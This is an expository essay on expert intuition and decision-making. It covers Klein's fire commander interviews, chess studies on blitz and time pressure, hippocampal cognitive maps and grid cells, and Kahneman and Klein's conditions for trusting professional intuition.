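The captain used his imagination mainly to work out what had already happened, but a lieutenant in one of the two rescues used his to test actions. He found a semi-conscious woman lying face down across the metal bars that held up a highway sign. The usual harness fastens at the front. He imagined turning her over to put it on and saw that this would endanger both her and his crew, while fastening it from behind would strain her back. The next standard device, a strap, had the same problem, and he could think of no other way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. Less than a minute after he began,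 he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which has one buckle and can go on from behind.

The belt was too big because it is made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman slid through it, luckily into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. Afterwards the lieutenant realised he could simply have tied a rope around her wrists. Mental simulation had helped him correctly rule out two devices, but he couldn't use it to catch a problem with a detail he had left out or to test an option he hadn't thought of.

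Sometimes recognition helps most by giving people the sense that something does not fit. Another captain took his crew into a house and sprayed water on flames in a back room. The water had little effect, and the room was unusually hot and quiet. He did not know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed into the basement, where the main fire had been burning. He credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, noise and effect of the water did not go together as they had in the fires he knew.

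### What the interviews can establish

The captain described that fire ten years after it happened, when he had long known what was under the floor. Most of the incidents were much more recent, half of them less than a year old, and people tend to remember unusual events at work better than routine ones. Still, someone who knows how an incident ended can easily remember the warning signs as clearer than they were.

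Klein and colleagues asked officers what they had seen, heard and thought at particular moments, because people who are simply asked why they did something tend to speculate. The researchers looked first for rules and comparisons between options, and considered other explanations only when they found neither. The officers kept insisting that they had not compared anything, so they were probably not just saying what the interviewers wanted to hear.

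But people can report only what they were aware of. If a commander can recognise a type of fire without knowing how, he might also reject a bad option without realising it. The interviews are good evidence that commanders seldom compare options consciously, but much weaker evidence about what happens outside awareness.

The figure of 81 per cent also depends heavily on what counts as a decision. If researchers include moments when the commander saw only one thing to do, most decisions will involve no comparison. Klein and colleagues found only 28 points at which more than one option came up, and by their lower count commanders compared options at 16 of them, or more than half. This doesn't contradict the model, because commanders had only one option in mind most of the time, but it is less striking than a finding that they almost never compare options.

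The team also had no formal check on whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way. They did not try to judge whether the decisions were correct, and they interviewed no beginners, who might also do the first thing that comes to mind but with worse results. The study therefore describes how experienced commanders say they decide, but cannot show that recognition makes them good at it. Klein and colleagues offered their model as a hypothesis for others to test.

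### Chess against the clock

Klein and colleagues noticed that their commanders resembled de Groot's grandmasters, who settled on a favourite move early and then examined it more and more deeply. In chess, researchers can also measure how good a decision was and how long it took. If expertise consists mainly of fast recognition, strong players should play almost as well when they have less time to think. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) reviews the studies on both sides and adds two new ones.

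In 2004, the psychologist Bruce Burns published some of the best-known evidence for the role of recognition in chess skill. He compared players' rankings in blitz tournaments, where each player has about five minutes for the whole game, with their ratings from slow games. Blitz rankings accounted for between 64 and 81 per cent of the variation in rankings by rating. Burns concluded that players differ in skill mostly because their fast processes differ.

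Vidulich and Tsang object that this leaves 19 to 36 per cent unexplained. A more serious problem is that Burns's figures measure who beats whom, so the ranking could stay exactly the same even if every player made twice as many mistakes at speed. Better players may also simply calculate faster. Chang and Lane (2016), in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess*, questioned the assumption that blitz leaves no room for calculation, finding that blitz players, especially strong ones, spend a good deal of time on a few selected moves. Strong players' blunders also took deeper calculation to spot than weaker players' blunders.

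In 1988, Roberta Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall compared the quality of the moves that three masters and three weaker club players each made in blitz and in slower games. The club players' moves got worse in blitz, but the masters' did not. This is roughly what we would expect if masters rely on recognition, but the study had only six players, and human experts rated the moves. Their ratings showed no difference between the masters and the club players in the slow games, although the masters should have won nearly all of them. A measure that misses such a large difference in skill could easily miss the effect of time pressure on a master. The study therefore only weakly supports ShadowBox Training's claim that expert chess players often play just as well at speed.

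Kasparov sometimes played a team of masters and grandmasters at once, which left him far less time for each game than his opponents had. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, calculated that he played at a rating of 2646 in these matches, compared with 2750 normally. They considered the drop slight and concluded that recognition contributed more to his strength than looking ahead did.

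The philosopher Barbara Montero thought a fall of 104 points was substantial, and the psychologist Frenk van Harreveld and his colleagues calculated that it would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to about sixtieth. Under the Elo system, a player with a 104-point lead should score about 65 per cent. The usual Kasparov would therefore have beaten the hurried one fairly comfortably, but the hurried one was still stronger than nearly everyone alive. We can't tell from either comparison how large the loss should have been if his skill depended mostly on recognition.

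The size of the loss is also uncertain. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* includes four more matches, and Kasparov's median performance rises to 2682. The middle half of his results spans more than 200 points, about twice the drop under debate.

### How many blunders are a lot?

In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used many more games to compare grandmasters' rapid play, which averaged less than 30 seconds per move, with slow play between the same players, at about three minutes per move. They used a chess program to find blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the best one. Players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the rapid ones. Chabris and Hearst took this as evidence that looking ahead matters more than Gobet and Simon had thought.

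Gobet replied that the same numbers could support the opposite view. With about a sixth of the time, the players made 36.5 per cent more blunders, or fewer than two extra per 1,000 moves. He argued that such a large cut in time should have hurt them more if they relied mainly on search.

This argument is less convincing than it looks, because the number of possibilities grows very quickly as a player looks further ahead. If a player considers two or three replies at every turn, six times as much thinking extends the calculation by only about one move for each side. A player who relied entirely on search might therefore lose only a little depth in a rapid game, and most blunders can be avoided without that extra depth. Without a theory that predicts the number of blunders, we can't judge whether 36.5 per cent is large or small.

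Gobet also criticised the measure because top-level games are often lost through small errors that add up, which a count of blunders will miss. He had never claimed that time makes no difference. On his account, players need both recognition and search, so they should play worse with less time.

Researchers have also studied how a player's choice changes during thinking. In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave players tactical positions, asked them to think aloud for up to five minutes, and used a computer to compare the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. The final moves were better in both the stronger group (average rating 2194) and the weaker group (1836). Overall, players kept their first move 45 per cent of the time. In easy positions, the stronger group kept it 73 per cent of the time and the weaker group 50 per cent. In difficult positions, the figures fell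 to 22 and 25 per cent.

So the stronger players could rely on their first idea in easy positions, but in difficult ones they abandoned it about as often as the weaker players did. Chassy and colleagues note that the "first" move was not really a first impression. Players usually spend a couple of minutes familiarizing themselves with the position before they propose a move (2.3 minutes on average in one of Gobet's studies). Moxley's first moves therefore probably already involved some deliberation. That makes them poor evidence about intuition, and the experiment may have underestimated how much thinking helps.

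These results are compatible with the recognition-primed decision model, in which people also test their first idea and sometimes drop it, but they go against the stronger claim that experts can normally just take the first option. The task may explain part of the difference. A fire commander needs an action that works, and finding a slightly better one is not worth a minute's delay. A tactical chess problem may have only one winning move, so a merely reasonable move fails. The kind of position matters too. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), less skilled players had more trouble with tactical positions, which depend on the next few moves, than with strategic ones, especially when short of time.

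### Grandmasters with seven seconds per move

Vidulich and Tsang designed a measure that includes small errors. They had the chess program Fritz evaluate every move in units of a pawn and compare it with the best move available. If the best move would have left White half a pawn ahead and White's actual move left the game even, that move scored 0.5. If Fritz found no better move, the score was zero. The average over all scored moves is called the expected blunder per move, though few players would call the loss of a tenth of a pawn a blunder.

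They applied it first to games from Wijk aan Zee, a Dutch town that hosts a prestigious chess tournament. In 1998 and 1999 the organisers added a blitz tournament to the usual slow one, and 20 grandmasters, including eight of the world's top ten, played in both. Players had about three minutes per move in the slow games and 7.5 seconds in blitz. Vidulich and Tsang used only games in which the same two players had met at both speeds, which gave 104 pairs.

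| | Slow games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moves with an error | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of an error, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Expected blunder per move | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Expected blunder per move, winners | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Expected blunder per move, losers | 0.39 | 0.57 |

On average, the grandmasters gave away a pawn's worth of advantage every five moves in slow games and every two or three moves in blitz. Eighteen of the 20 did worse in blitz. Losers scored much worse than winners at both speeds, and the two sides in drawn games scored about the same, so the measure seems to reflect how well people played.

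This clearly refutes the idea that the best players are immune to time pressure, as Calderwood's three masters had seemed to be. Vidulich and Tsang also say it contradicts the view that intuition is the primary basis of expertise, but that is harder to establish. The players had one twenty-fourth of the usual time, and their errors roughly doubled, so Gobet could make the same reply as before. The study included no weaker players, so we can't tell whether a grandmaster in blitz still plays better than a master with plenty of time. Time also helps recognition itself, because someone who looks at a board for three minutes will notice patterns they would miss in seven seconds.

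Their second study is more revealing because the players chose how to spend their time. It covers 11 world championship matches between seven champions, from Mikhail Botvinnik to Kasparov, for which published reports gave the time taken for every move. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves and then received more time. Players averaged more than six minutes per move on moves 11 to 20, but less than two minutes per move on the last five before the deadline.

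Errors increased steadily from move 21 to move 40. At move 41, when the players got more time, they slowed down and their errors dropped sharply. The positions are unlikely to explain such a sudden change, because nothing about the board makes move 41 special. The drop may be partly due to which games were left, since a player who blundered badly at move 39 might resign soon afterwards and would then not count in the later averages.

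Vidulich and Tsang also compared fast moves, which took less than a minute, with slower ones. The fast moves were better except in moves 36 to 40, just before the deadline, when their error score rose sharply. Fast moves made with more than five minutes left were also much better than those made with five minutes or less. A world champion who had more than five minutes had usually chosen to move quickly, while one with less time had little alternative.

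Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* describes a study of professional tournaments in which longer thinking was associated with worse moves, even in positions that a computer judged equally difficult. The headline implies that the longer thinking caused the worse moves. But the computer's rating doesn't account for whether a player recognises the position. A player who does may find it easy, while one who doesn't may find it hard and so think longer. Long thinking may therefore be a sign of difficulty, just as a long hospital stay is often a sign of poor health. Silicon Canals describes a paper in which players with more time overall made better moves, although the moves they spent longest on were worse.

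The champions' errors are consistent with this explanation. They made the fewest errors on fast moves, but those errors were large, equivalent to losing more than a pawn on average. Errors were more frequent but smaller the longer they thought. They probably spent longer on difficult positions, where the best move is hard to find but thinking can still prevent a serious mistake.

A fast move is still not necessarily intuitive. Players also think during their opponent's turn, and someone who has spent ten minutes preparing for a particular reply can answer it instantly, so the move is recorded as taking less than a minute. Vidulich and Tsang acknowledge that they cannot separate such moves from real intuitions in their data, and suggest having people play a computer that always replies at once, so that they can think only on their own time. They also had no direct measure of each position's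 difficulty. These problems affect the comparison of fast and slow moves more than the main blitz result, although blitz players can also think during their opponent's turn, so 7.5 seconds somewhat understates how long they had.

### Knowing when to stop and think

Vidulich and Tsang conclude that elite players are especially good at deciding when to rely on intuition and when to deliberate. That decision must depend partly on recognition, since a player cannot calculate everything to find out what is worth calculating. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* mentions that players train their intuition to identify critical positions, where it is worth spending time.

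Carol-anne Moulton and her colleagues saw something similar in experienced surgeons who operated while listening to music or chatting with their team. When the surgeons reached a difficult step or found something unexpected, they slowed down, turned off the music or asked for silence. The firefighter who noticed that a room was too hot and too quiet got the same kind of signal, but he had no time to work out the reason, so he had to leave.

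Recognition also contributes to the deliberation that follows. Gobet wrote a program called SEARCH to model how players look ahead, and gave it 150,000 chunks to approximate a grandmaster. Gobet reports that templates suggested 62 per cent of the moves it considered, chunks 23 per cent, and general rules of thumb 15 per cent. The patterns suggested moves automatically, which made it easier to look further ahead, but they also provided an evaluation of the position, which often made looking further unnecessary. If people think in a similar way, better recognition makes each minute of calculation more productive, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of a grandmaster's skill is recognition.

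A computer that chooses chess moves by pattern recognition alone can play badly or very well. CHUMP, which Gobet and Peter Jansen wrote in the 1990s, worked this way and played badly. A neural network that Google DeepMind researchers trained in 2024 reached grandmaster level in online blitz without looking ahead during games. However, it had learned from an enormous number of positions that a searching program had evaluated, so its success is not evidence that human grandmasters play without calculating.

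Outside chess, deliberation matters most when experts meet something they have never practised. In January 2009 a flock of birds disabled both engines of an airliner over New York. Captain Chesley Sullenberger had almost 20,000 hours of flying experience, but his flight simulators couldn't simulate a water landing, and he had only read about and discussed one in a classroom. In less than four minutes, he considered several options and landed on the Hudson River. The commanders at the pumping station had days and made no progress for most of that time, so time to deliberate is not enough. Sullenberger presumably needed his experience of ordinary flying to judge quickly how far the plane could glide and what each option would involve.

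Training can encourage experts to deliberate a little more, even in emergencies. Sabrina Cohen-Hatton and colleagues observed British fire commanders at work and found, much as Klein had, that they tended to act without making an explicit plan. Cohen-Hatton worried that a cue might trigger an action that was wrong for the operation as a whole. She and Robert Honey then taught experienced commanders to ask themselves what they were trying to achieve, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefits justified the risks. In simulated incidents, the trained commanders were more likely to plan before acting, and they responded to unexpected events just as quickly as before.

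## How the mind maps relations between experiences

Captain Sullenberger had no earlier water landing to recognise. Recognition can explain how his knowledge of gliding came to mind, but not how he used it to judge a new situation well. Most experts regularly face a milder version of this problem, because no two fires or patients are quite the same.

### Intuitions about something new

In 1994 the management scholar Henry Mintzberg raised an objection similar to de Groot's, that Simon's account left out new solutions. Simon had described intuition as "analyses frozen into habit", and Mintzberg replied that intuition puts things together, which nobody can do by taking them apart. Dörfler and Ackermann (2012), in *Understanding intuition*, suspect that the disagreement was partly about words, since Simon may have used "analysis" for any thinking that isn't intuitive.

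Dörfler and Ackermann distinguish intuitive judgement, which evaluates something, such as whether a line of research is worth pursuing, from intuitive insight, which creates new knowledge. Their best-known example of insight is the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had long tried to prove that a certain class of functions could not exist. As he stepped onto a vehicle during an excursion, he suddenly saw that they could exist and how to define some of them. He felt certain at once, though he had no time to check.

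Gobet and Chassy would call Poincaré's experience insight rather than intuition, because it came after a long and fruitless search. Dörfler and Ackermann call it intuition because the problem was open-ended, unlike a puzzle with one checkable answer, so the disagreement is partly about how to define the terms. The evidence is also weak. People retell Poincaré's story because he was right, and nobody has counted the mathematicians who felt just as certain of something false. Dörfler and Ackermann acknowledge that they have no observations or experiments designed to test their distinction.

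In 1999, Mary Crossan, Henry Lane and Roderick White proposed that people use expert intuition to apply past patterns, and entrepreneurial intuition to make new connections and sense what might become possible. Dörfler and Ackermann object that a person can be both expert and entrepreneurial, and probably needs some expertise to be entrepreneurial. This seems right, because even an original business idea has to draw on what its inventor knows about customers, costs and technology. It is harder to explain how people store this knowledge in a way that lets them form new ideas from it. Many psychologists think people store relations between things as well as the things themselves.

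### Tolman's rats

A cognitive map is a mental representation of how places, things or ideas relate that lets a person or animal infer things they never learned directly. Management researchers also use the term for cause maps, which are diagrams of a person's beliefs about cause and effect. The American psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the idea of a cognitive map to explain how rats behave in mazes. Many of his contemporaries thought a rat learned a maze as a chain of habits, such as turning left at one corner and right at the next.

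In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik gave rats a short, a medium and a long path to food. The short and medium paths shared their last stretch. Once the rats knew the maze, the experimenters blocked that stretch. The rats ran into the block, turned back and mostly took the long path, although the medium one was normally their second choice. Habit alone would have sent them down the medium path and back into the block.

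In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues tested whether rats could find a shortcut. They trained the rats to reach food by a roundabout route, then closed it and opened 18 new paths that fanned out. About 36 per cent of the rats chose a path that led almost straight to where the food had been, far more than chose any other. This result is less convincing than the detour, because a lamp had been shining near the food and the rats may have headed towards it. Tolman concluded from such behaviour that animals have an internal model of their surroundings. Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The hippocampus as a generative model* that this model lets an animal predict the consequences of its actions, including taking routes it has never tried.

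### Place cells and grid cells

Tolman had no way to look for the map in the brain. In the 1970s, John O'Keefe and his colleagues recorded from single cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, while rats moved around a platform. Each of these "place cells" fired only when the rat was in a particular spot, and other cells fired when it moved elsewhere. Most place cells fired in the same spots even in darkness. Researchers can therefore work out fairly well where the rat is from which cells are firing.

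Grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. According to Thompson and Parkinson (2024), in *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment*, each grid cell fires at many places. These places form a regular lattice of triangles, like the points where lines cross on triangular graph paper, and researchers saw the pattern only when they gave rats a larger enclosure. Place cells change the spots where they fire when a rat enters a new environment, whereas grid cells keep their lattice. Many researchers think grid cells measure distance and direction in any environment, while place cells record where the animal is in a particular one.

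Researchers discovered both kinds of cell in small, flat, uniform boxes, unlike the burrows and woodland where rats live. Even in a uniform box, the lattice distorts near food or shelter. Thompson and Parkinson argue that the brain also uses cognitive graphs, which record how some important places connect but not exactly how far apart they are. Similarly, the London Underground diagram shows where to change trains but does not show distances accurately. An expert's knowledge of what tends to lead to what may be more like this diagram than a scale map.

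Some cells in the hippocampus also respond to more than location. "Splitter cells" fire differently on the same stretch of track depending on whether the rat is about to turn left or right. Nalluru and colleagues take this as evidence that the hippocampus represents hidden features of a situation, which an animal has to infer, much as a child infers from wet pavement and puddles that it is a rainy day. They propose that the hippocampus can also run this process in reverse to generate examples the animal has never met, which is close to what de Groot wanted from intuition. Their proposal is a theory that combines many experiments on memory and inference, but those experiments were not about expertise.

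### Maps of birds and people

If the brain uses the same system for ideas as for places, grid cells should also respond when people think about things that have no location. Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues tested this in 2016 with pictures of birds whose necks and legs varied in length. Each bird was therefore a point in a two-dimensional space, and a smooth change in its shape was a movement in some direction. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes how people first learned to match certain birds with Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing for another four, and then chose the symbol it would have led to.

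A brain scanner can't record single grid cells, so Constantinescu's team looked for an indirect sign of them. A straight line along one of the lattice's axes passes through more of its points than a line between the axes. Activity in a region with many aligned grid cells should therefore rise and fall six times as the direction of travel turns through a full circle. Researchers model this as cos(6[θ − φ]), where θ is the direction of travel and φ is the orientation of the person's grid. It equals 1 when the directions line up, −1 when they are 30 degrees apart, and 1 again at 60 degrees. Constantinescu and colleagues found this six-fold pattern in the entorhinal cortex and in part of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

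*Inferences on a multidimensional social hierarchy use a grid-like code* (Park, Miller and Boorman, 2021) used qualities that, unlike the birds' necks and legs, were not visible. Its 21 participants learned about 16 people who differed in competence and popularity. Participants saw only pairs who were one rank apart on one of these qualities, and had to learn by trial and error which person ranked higher. They learned the two qualities on separate days and never saw the whole hierarchy.

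In the scanner, participants chose the better of two business partners for a given entrepreneur. The value of a partnership was the higher of the pair's two competence ranks multiplied by the higher of their popularity ranks. Suppose an entrepreneur ranks 4 for competence and 1 for popularity. A partner with ranks of 3 and 2 gives 4 × 2 = 8, while a partner with ranks of 1 and 3 gives 4 × 3 = 12. The second partner is the better choice, even though her ranks add up to less. Participants received no feedback on these decisions, but those who had passed a practice test with over 95 per cent accuracy got 98.7 per cent of the choices right.

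That score doesn't prove they used a map, since anyone who remembered the ranks could have done the multiplication. The brain scans are more informative. The closer two people were in the combined hierarchy, the more similar the activity they evoked in participants' hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. The relation was reliable but weak, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.07 for each quality alone. Park and colleagues also found the six-fold pattern for the imagined line from the entrepreneur to each partner, both in the original scans and more than a week later. They did not find four-, five-, seven- or eight-fold patterns, so a general effect of direction is an unlikely explanation. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space*, a later study with a similar design, also reports a grid-like pattern in the entorhinal cortex.

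### Learning what can be done

Experts also need to know what they can do in a situation and what will happen if they do it. Barnaveli, Viganò and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal-entorhinal cognitive maps and cortical motor system represent action plans*, trained 46 people in virtual reality to set two five-position joysticks. One joystick set the probability that they could catch a ball, and the other set the probability that the ball would stay visible in flight. After two days, participants could compare the outcomes of two joystick settings with 94 per cent accuracy. The six-fold pattern appeared in the entorhinal cortex while they did so, though the effect was modest.

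In *Action information is integrated into entorhinal representations of conceptual space*, Eperon, Doeller and colleagues (2026) taught people which numbers could change into which others. For one participant, 22 could become 23 or 24, while 23 could become 21 or 22. The rules repeated every five numbers, so 27 could become 28 or 29. By the second day, participants chose the right change for 88.8 per cent of numbers they had never seen in the task, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They could work out where a new number such as 27 belonged in the structure without having a memory of it to retrieve.

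Eperon and colleagues also found that numbers that allowed similar changes produced similar activity in the right entorhinal cortex, but not the left. About a quarter of participants said they calculated the answers, and another third said they combined calculation with memory, so participants were often deliberating rather than relying on intuition. The experiment shows how someone could learn to judge unfamiliar cases, but not that experts do so within seconds.

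Knowledge of a structure may also become more general over several days. Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026), in *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, taught 23 people two networks of the same 17 objects. The networks had the same shape, but each object had a different place in the second network than in the first. The participants trained for three days, had a scan the next day, and had a second scan between a day and a week later.

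The brain responds less strongly to something that resembles what came just before it. The researchers used this effect by showing an object from one network and then an object from the other, and checking whether the response was weaker when the two occupied nearby positions in the shared shape. The response in the medial prefrontal cortex was weaker for nearby positions, but only at the second scan. By then, the brain was apparently representing the shape separately from the objects in it. This would help people carry relations from one subject to another, as they do in structure mapping. Baram and colleagues suggest that the brain consolidated the memories in the days between scans. But participants had also practised the task during the first scan, and they did better at the second, so practice might explain part of the change.

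### How a map can price something new

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a mathematical version of a map that predicts. It is a table showing how much of each situation a person can expect from now on, given where they are:

M = (I − γT)⁻¹

T is a table whose entry in row A and column B is the probability that B comes immediately after A. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it stands for the present moment. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much each further step counts. The exponent −1 means the matrix inverse, which here equals the sum of all future steps, I + γT + γ²T² and so on.

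Suppose a manager has often seen a late delivery (A) lead to the team working nights (B), and then to a missed deadline (C), where the story ends. With γ = 0.5, the table is:

| Now at | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: late delivery | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B: working nights | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C: missed deadline | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The row for A contains 1 for the late delivery itself, 0.5 for the night work one step ahead, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the missed deadline two steps ahead. The entries below the diagonal are zero because the sequence never runs backwards.

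Now a client introduces an £8,000 penalty for missed deadlines. The manager can multiply it by the last column to get a cost of 0.25 × £8,000 = £2,000 for a late delivery and £4,000 for night work. (If γ is the chance that the trouble continues to the next stage, these are the expected costs.) Because the penalty is new, she has never seen a late delivery lead to one, but she has good reason to worry more about the next late delivery. If her brain does something similar, she might feel more uneasy without being aware of any multiplication.

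The table is less useful when the steps themselves change. If the manager hires temporary staff so that night work no longer leads to missed deadlines, her stored row for A will still contain 0.25 until she updates it. Tolman's rats had this problem when the experimenters blocked the shared stretch. A rat relying only on a stored M would still have expected the medium path to lead to food. To choose the long path, it had to change T and work out the consequences again. The table also has no entry for a shortcut across ground the rat has never crossed.

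Nalluru and colleagues note that the successor representation explains several properties of place and grid cells but not how the brain infers what situation it is in. The manager cannot use her table until she realises that she is dealing with a late delivery. She can recognise which row applies, perhaps by matching a chunk in memory, and then use the map to work out what to expect. The recognition and map accounts are therefore more compatible than the argument over Simon's "nothing more" suggests.

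### Concepts as regions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors uses distance to explain how people classify things they have never seen before. *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* (Gärdenfors, 2024) describes concepts as regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as size, sweetness or brightness. Similar things are close together in this space. Gärdenfors expects a simple property such as a colour to occupy a convex region, meaning that anything between two members also belongs to it. For example, if two shades are both red, so is every shade between them. Studies of colour words in many languages support this.

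People can learn such regions from very few examples. In the simplest version of the theory, they average the examples of each concept to get a prototype, or typical case, and assign anything new to the nearest prototype. Suppose a cook rates apples for sweetness and firmness, and her eating apples average 8 for sweetness and 6 for firmness, while her cooking apples average 3 and 7. A new apple scores 5 and 6. It is 3 units from the eating prototype and about 2.2 from the cooking prototype, so she treats it as a cooking apple, although it matches none she has tried. This rule puts the boundary halfway between each pair of neighbouring prototypes, which always produces convex regions.

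Gärdenfors also lets some qualities count more than others, depending on the context. If the cook cared almost entirely about firmness, she would class the same apple with the eating apples. Two people with the same experience could disagree about a new case because they weigh its features differently. The theory is less helpful when someone doesn't yet know which features matter, and learning that may be much of what separates an expert from a beginner. Averaging can also misrepresent the typical case. If a disease causes either a high or a low temperature, its patients' average temperature can be close to normal, even though a patient with a normal temperature is not typical.

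### From the scanner to the workplace

The six-fold pattern is only indirect evidence of grid cells, because a scanner measures changes in blood flow and oxygen across thousands of cells. The pattern is not universal, as the title of *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* indicates for speech sounds. Even where it appears, it may not guide people's choices. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, Yu, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had people learn the positions of several targets, then rotated all the targets by the same angle without warning. People adjusted quickly by using the targets' relative positions. The grid-like signal in the parietal cortex also rotated, but it lagged behind their behaviour, so it can hardly have caused their first correct responses.

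Studies of brain damage give more direct evidence that the hippocampus matters for relations. Brown, Valoumas and Dulas (2026), in *Hippocampal relational memory and spatial reconstruction*, review experiments in which people study a few objects on a table and then try to put them back where they were. People with hippocampal damage often swap objects, and in one study did so even when there were only two. They seem to remember the positions fairly well but not which object goes where. Some patients also have trouble with nonspatial relations, so the hippocampus may connect things in general, not just spatially.

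None of this research tested professional judgement. Participants in the scanning experiments learned artificial facts over a few days, and the spaces usually had two well-defined dimensions. Klein's fire officers had spent much of their working lives learning something far less orderly. The clearest evidence from a profession comes from London taxi drivers, who have to memorise the city's streets. In 2000, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues found that these drivers had a larger rear hippocampus than other people. A later study followed trainees and found growth there only in those who qualified. These studies link the hippocampus to professional knowledge of streets, but a nurse's knowledge of illness may work quite differently.

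Chess provides some evidence about more abstract relations. In 2007, Alexandre Linhares and Paulo Brum asked players to sort 20 positions into pairs by strategic similarity. Experts almost always paired strategically similar positions, even when the pieces stood in different places, while novices found only about half of these pairs and often matched positions that merely looked alike. This shows that experts can find strategic similarity when asked, but not that they rely on it when choosing a move. It also doesn't show whether they find it with a map or by recognising a familiar plan in each position separately. A better test would be to ask experienced professionals how similar they find cases from their own work, and check whether those ratings predict their quick judgements about cases they have never seen.

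## When an expert's intuition deserves trust

An intuition can only be as good as the patterns the person had a chance to learn. Experienced investors and fire commanders learn in much the same way, by storing patterns from many past cases. But a commander who senses that a building is about to collapse has good reason to act on the feeling, while an investor who senses that a share is about to rise is probably guessing.

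Klein and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists with opposite attitudes to professional judgement, spent several years working out when expert intuition can be trusted. Klein's fireground research had left him impressed by experts. Kahneman was known for experiments on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, and the errors they cause, and he admitted that he enjoyed seeing overconfident "pseudo-experts" fail. They expected to disagree about a great deal but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they accept Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, and conclude that it develops only under two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, which have a stable relation to what they indicate. The person must also have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

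### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

A burning building very probably shows signs before it collapses, even if no commander can list them. But if public information showed that a share would soon rise, investors would already have bought it and pushed the price up. Someone who studies public information about shares for thirty years may therefore find nothing in it that predicts prices.

Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting is equally hopeless. Their evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected nearly 30,000 predictions from 284 experts over 20 years. The experts' long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein infer that the task is impossible, since even people with every advantage failed at it. But someone who forecasts events ten years ahead must wait ten years for feedback, so Tetlock's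 experts may have lacked both valid cues and a chance to learn.

An environment can have valid cues and still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands but learns to recognise bets that pay off on average. Valid cues also don't help someone who has never had the chance to learn them. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding of the structural supports had been unexpectedly damaged. There may well have been signs of what would happen, but the firefighters had never been in such a fire. Kahneman (2011), in *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, adds that anaesthetists have a better chance to develop intuitions than radiologists. Presumably, this is because an anaesthetist sees within minutes how the patient responds, while a radiologist may never find out whether a diagnosis was right.

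In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on many professions. He found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, grain inspectors, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. He attributed the difference partly to how predictable the outcomes were and how good the feedback was, which are much like Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. He also thought expertise develops more easily in judging things that stay the same, such as soil samples, than in judging people who change, such as patients in therapy.

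These lists support the two conditions but are a weak test of them, because the researchers already knew which professions did well when they looked for an explanation. It is easy to decide afterwards that a profession with poor results must have an unpredictable environment.

### One job, several kinds of task

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but do much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe that most professionals have it. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will sell its products, but that doesn't help much in judging whether its shares are underpriced, because other investors can see the company's prospects too.

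Colleagues and clients can't easily tell where such a person's skill ends, and often neither can the person. The analyst has received plenty of feedback showing that she understands the company, so she feels confident about its shares too. It is therefore more useful to ask whether someone is an expert at a particular task than whether they are an expert in general. Wilson and Kiely (2023), in *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, apply this to sports clubs, where the same group of people may choose tactics for a match, plan the team's conditioning and decide how to rehabilitate an injured player. Some of these decisions have more predictable results than others, so experience may be a good guide to only some of them.

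Even political forecasting seems to include both kinds of task. In 2011 a US intelligence research agency started a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions that had definite answers and deadlines, such as whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before 10 May 2014. Wilson and Kiely report that a team of amateurs, recruited by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat the academic teams, regularly outperformed intelligence analysts who had classified information, and became more accurate over time. So some political events can be predicted, at least when the deadline is fairly close and forecasters learn whether they were right. But the forecasters had time to deliberate, and the organisers hoped to benefit from combining many opinions, so we can learn little from the tournament about how far to trust one person's quick intuition.

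### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

In the early twentieth century, a New York physician became known for recognising typhoid before other doctors could. He believed that the tongue showed early signs of the disease, so he went from patient to patient feeling their tongues. The patients he picked out did develop typhoid, because he was infecting them with his hands.

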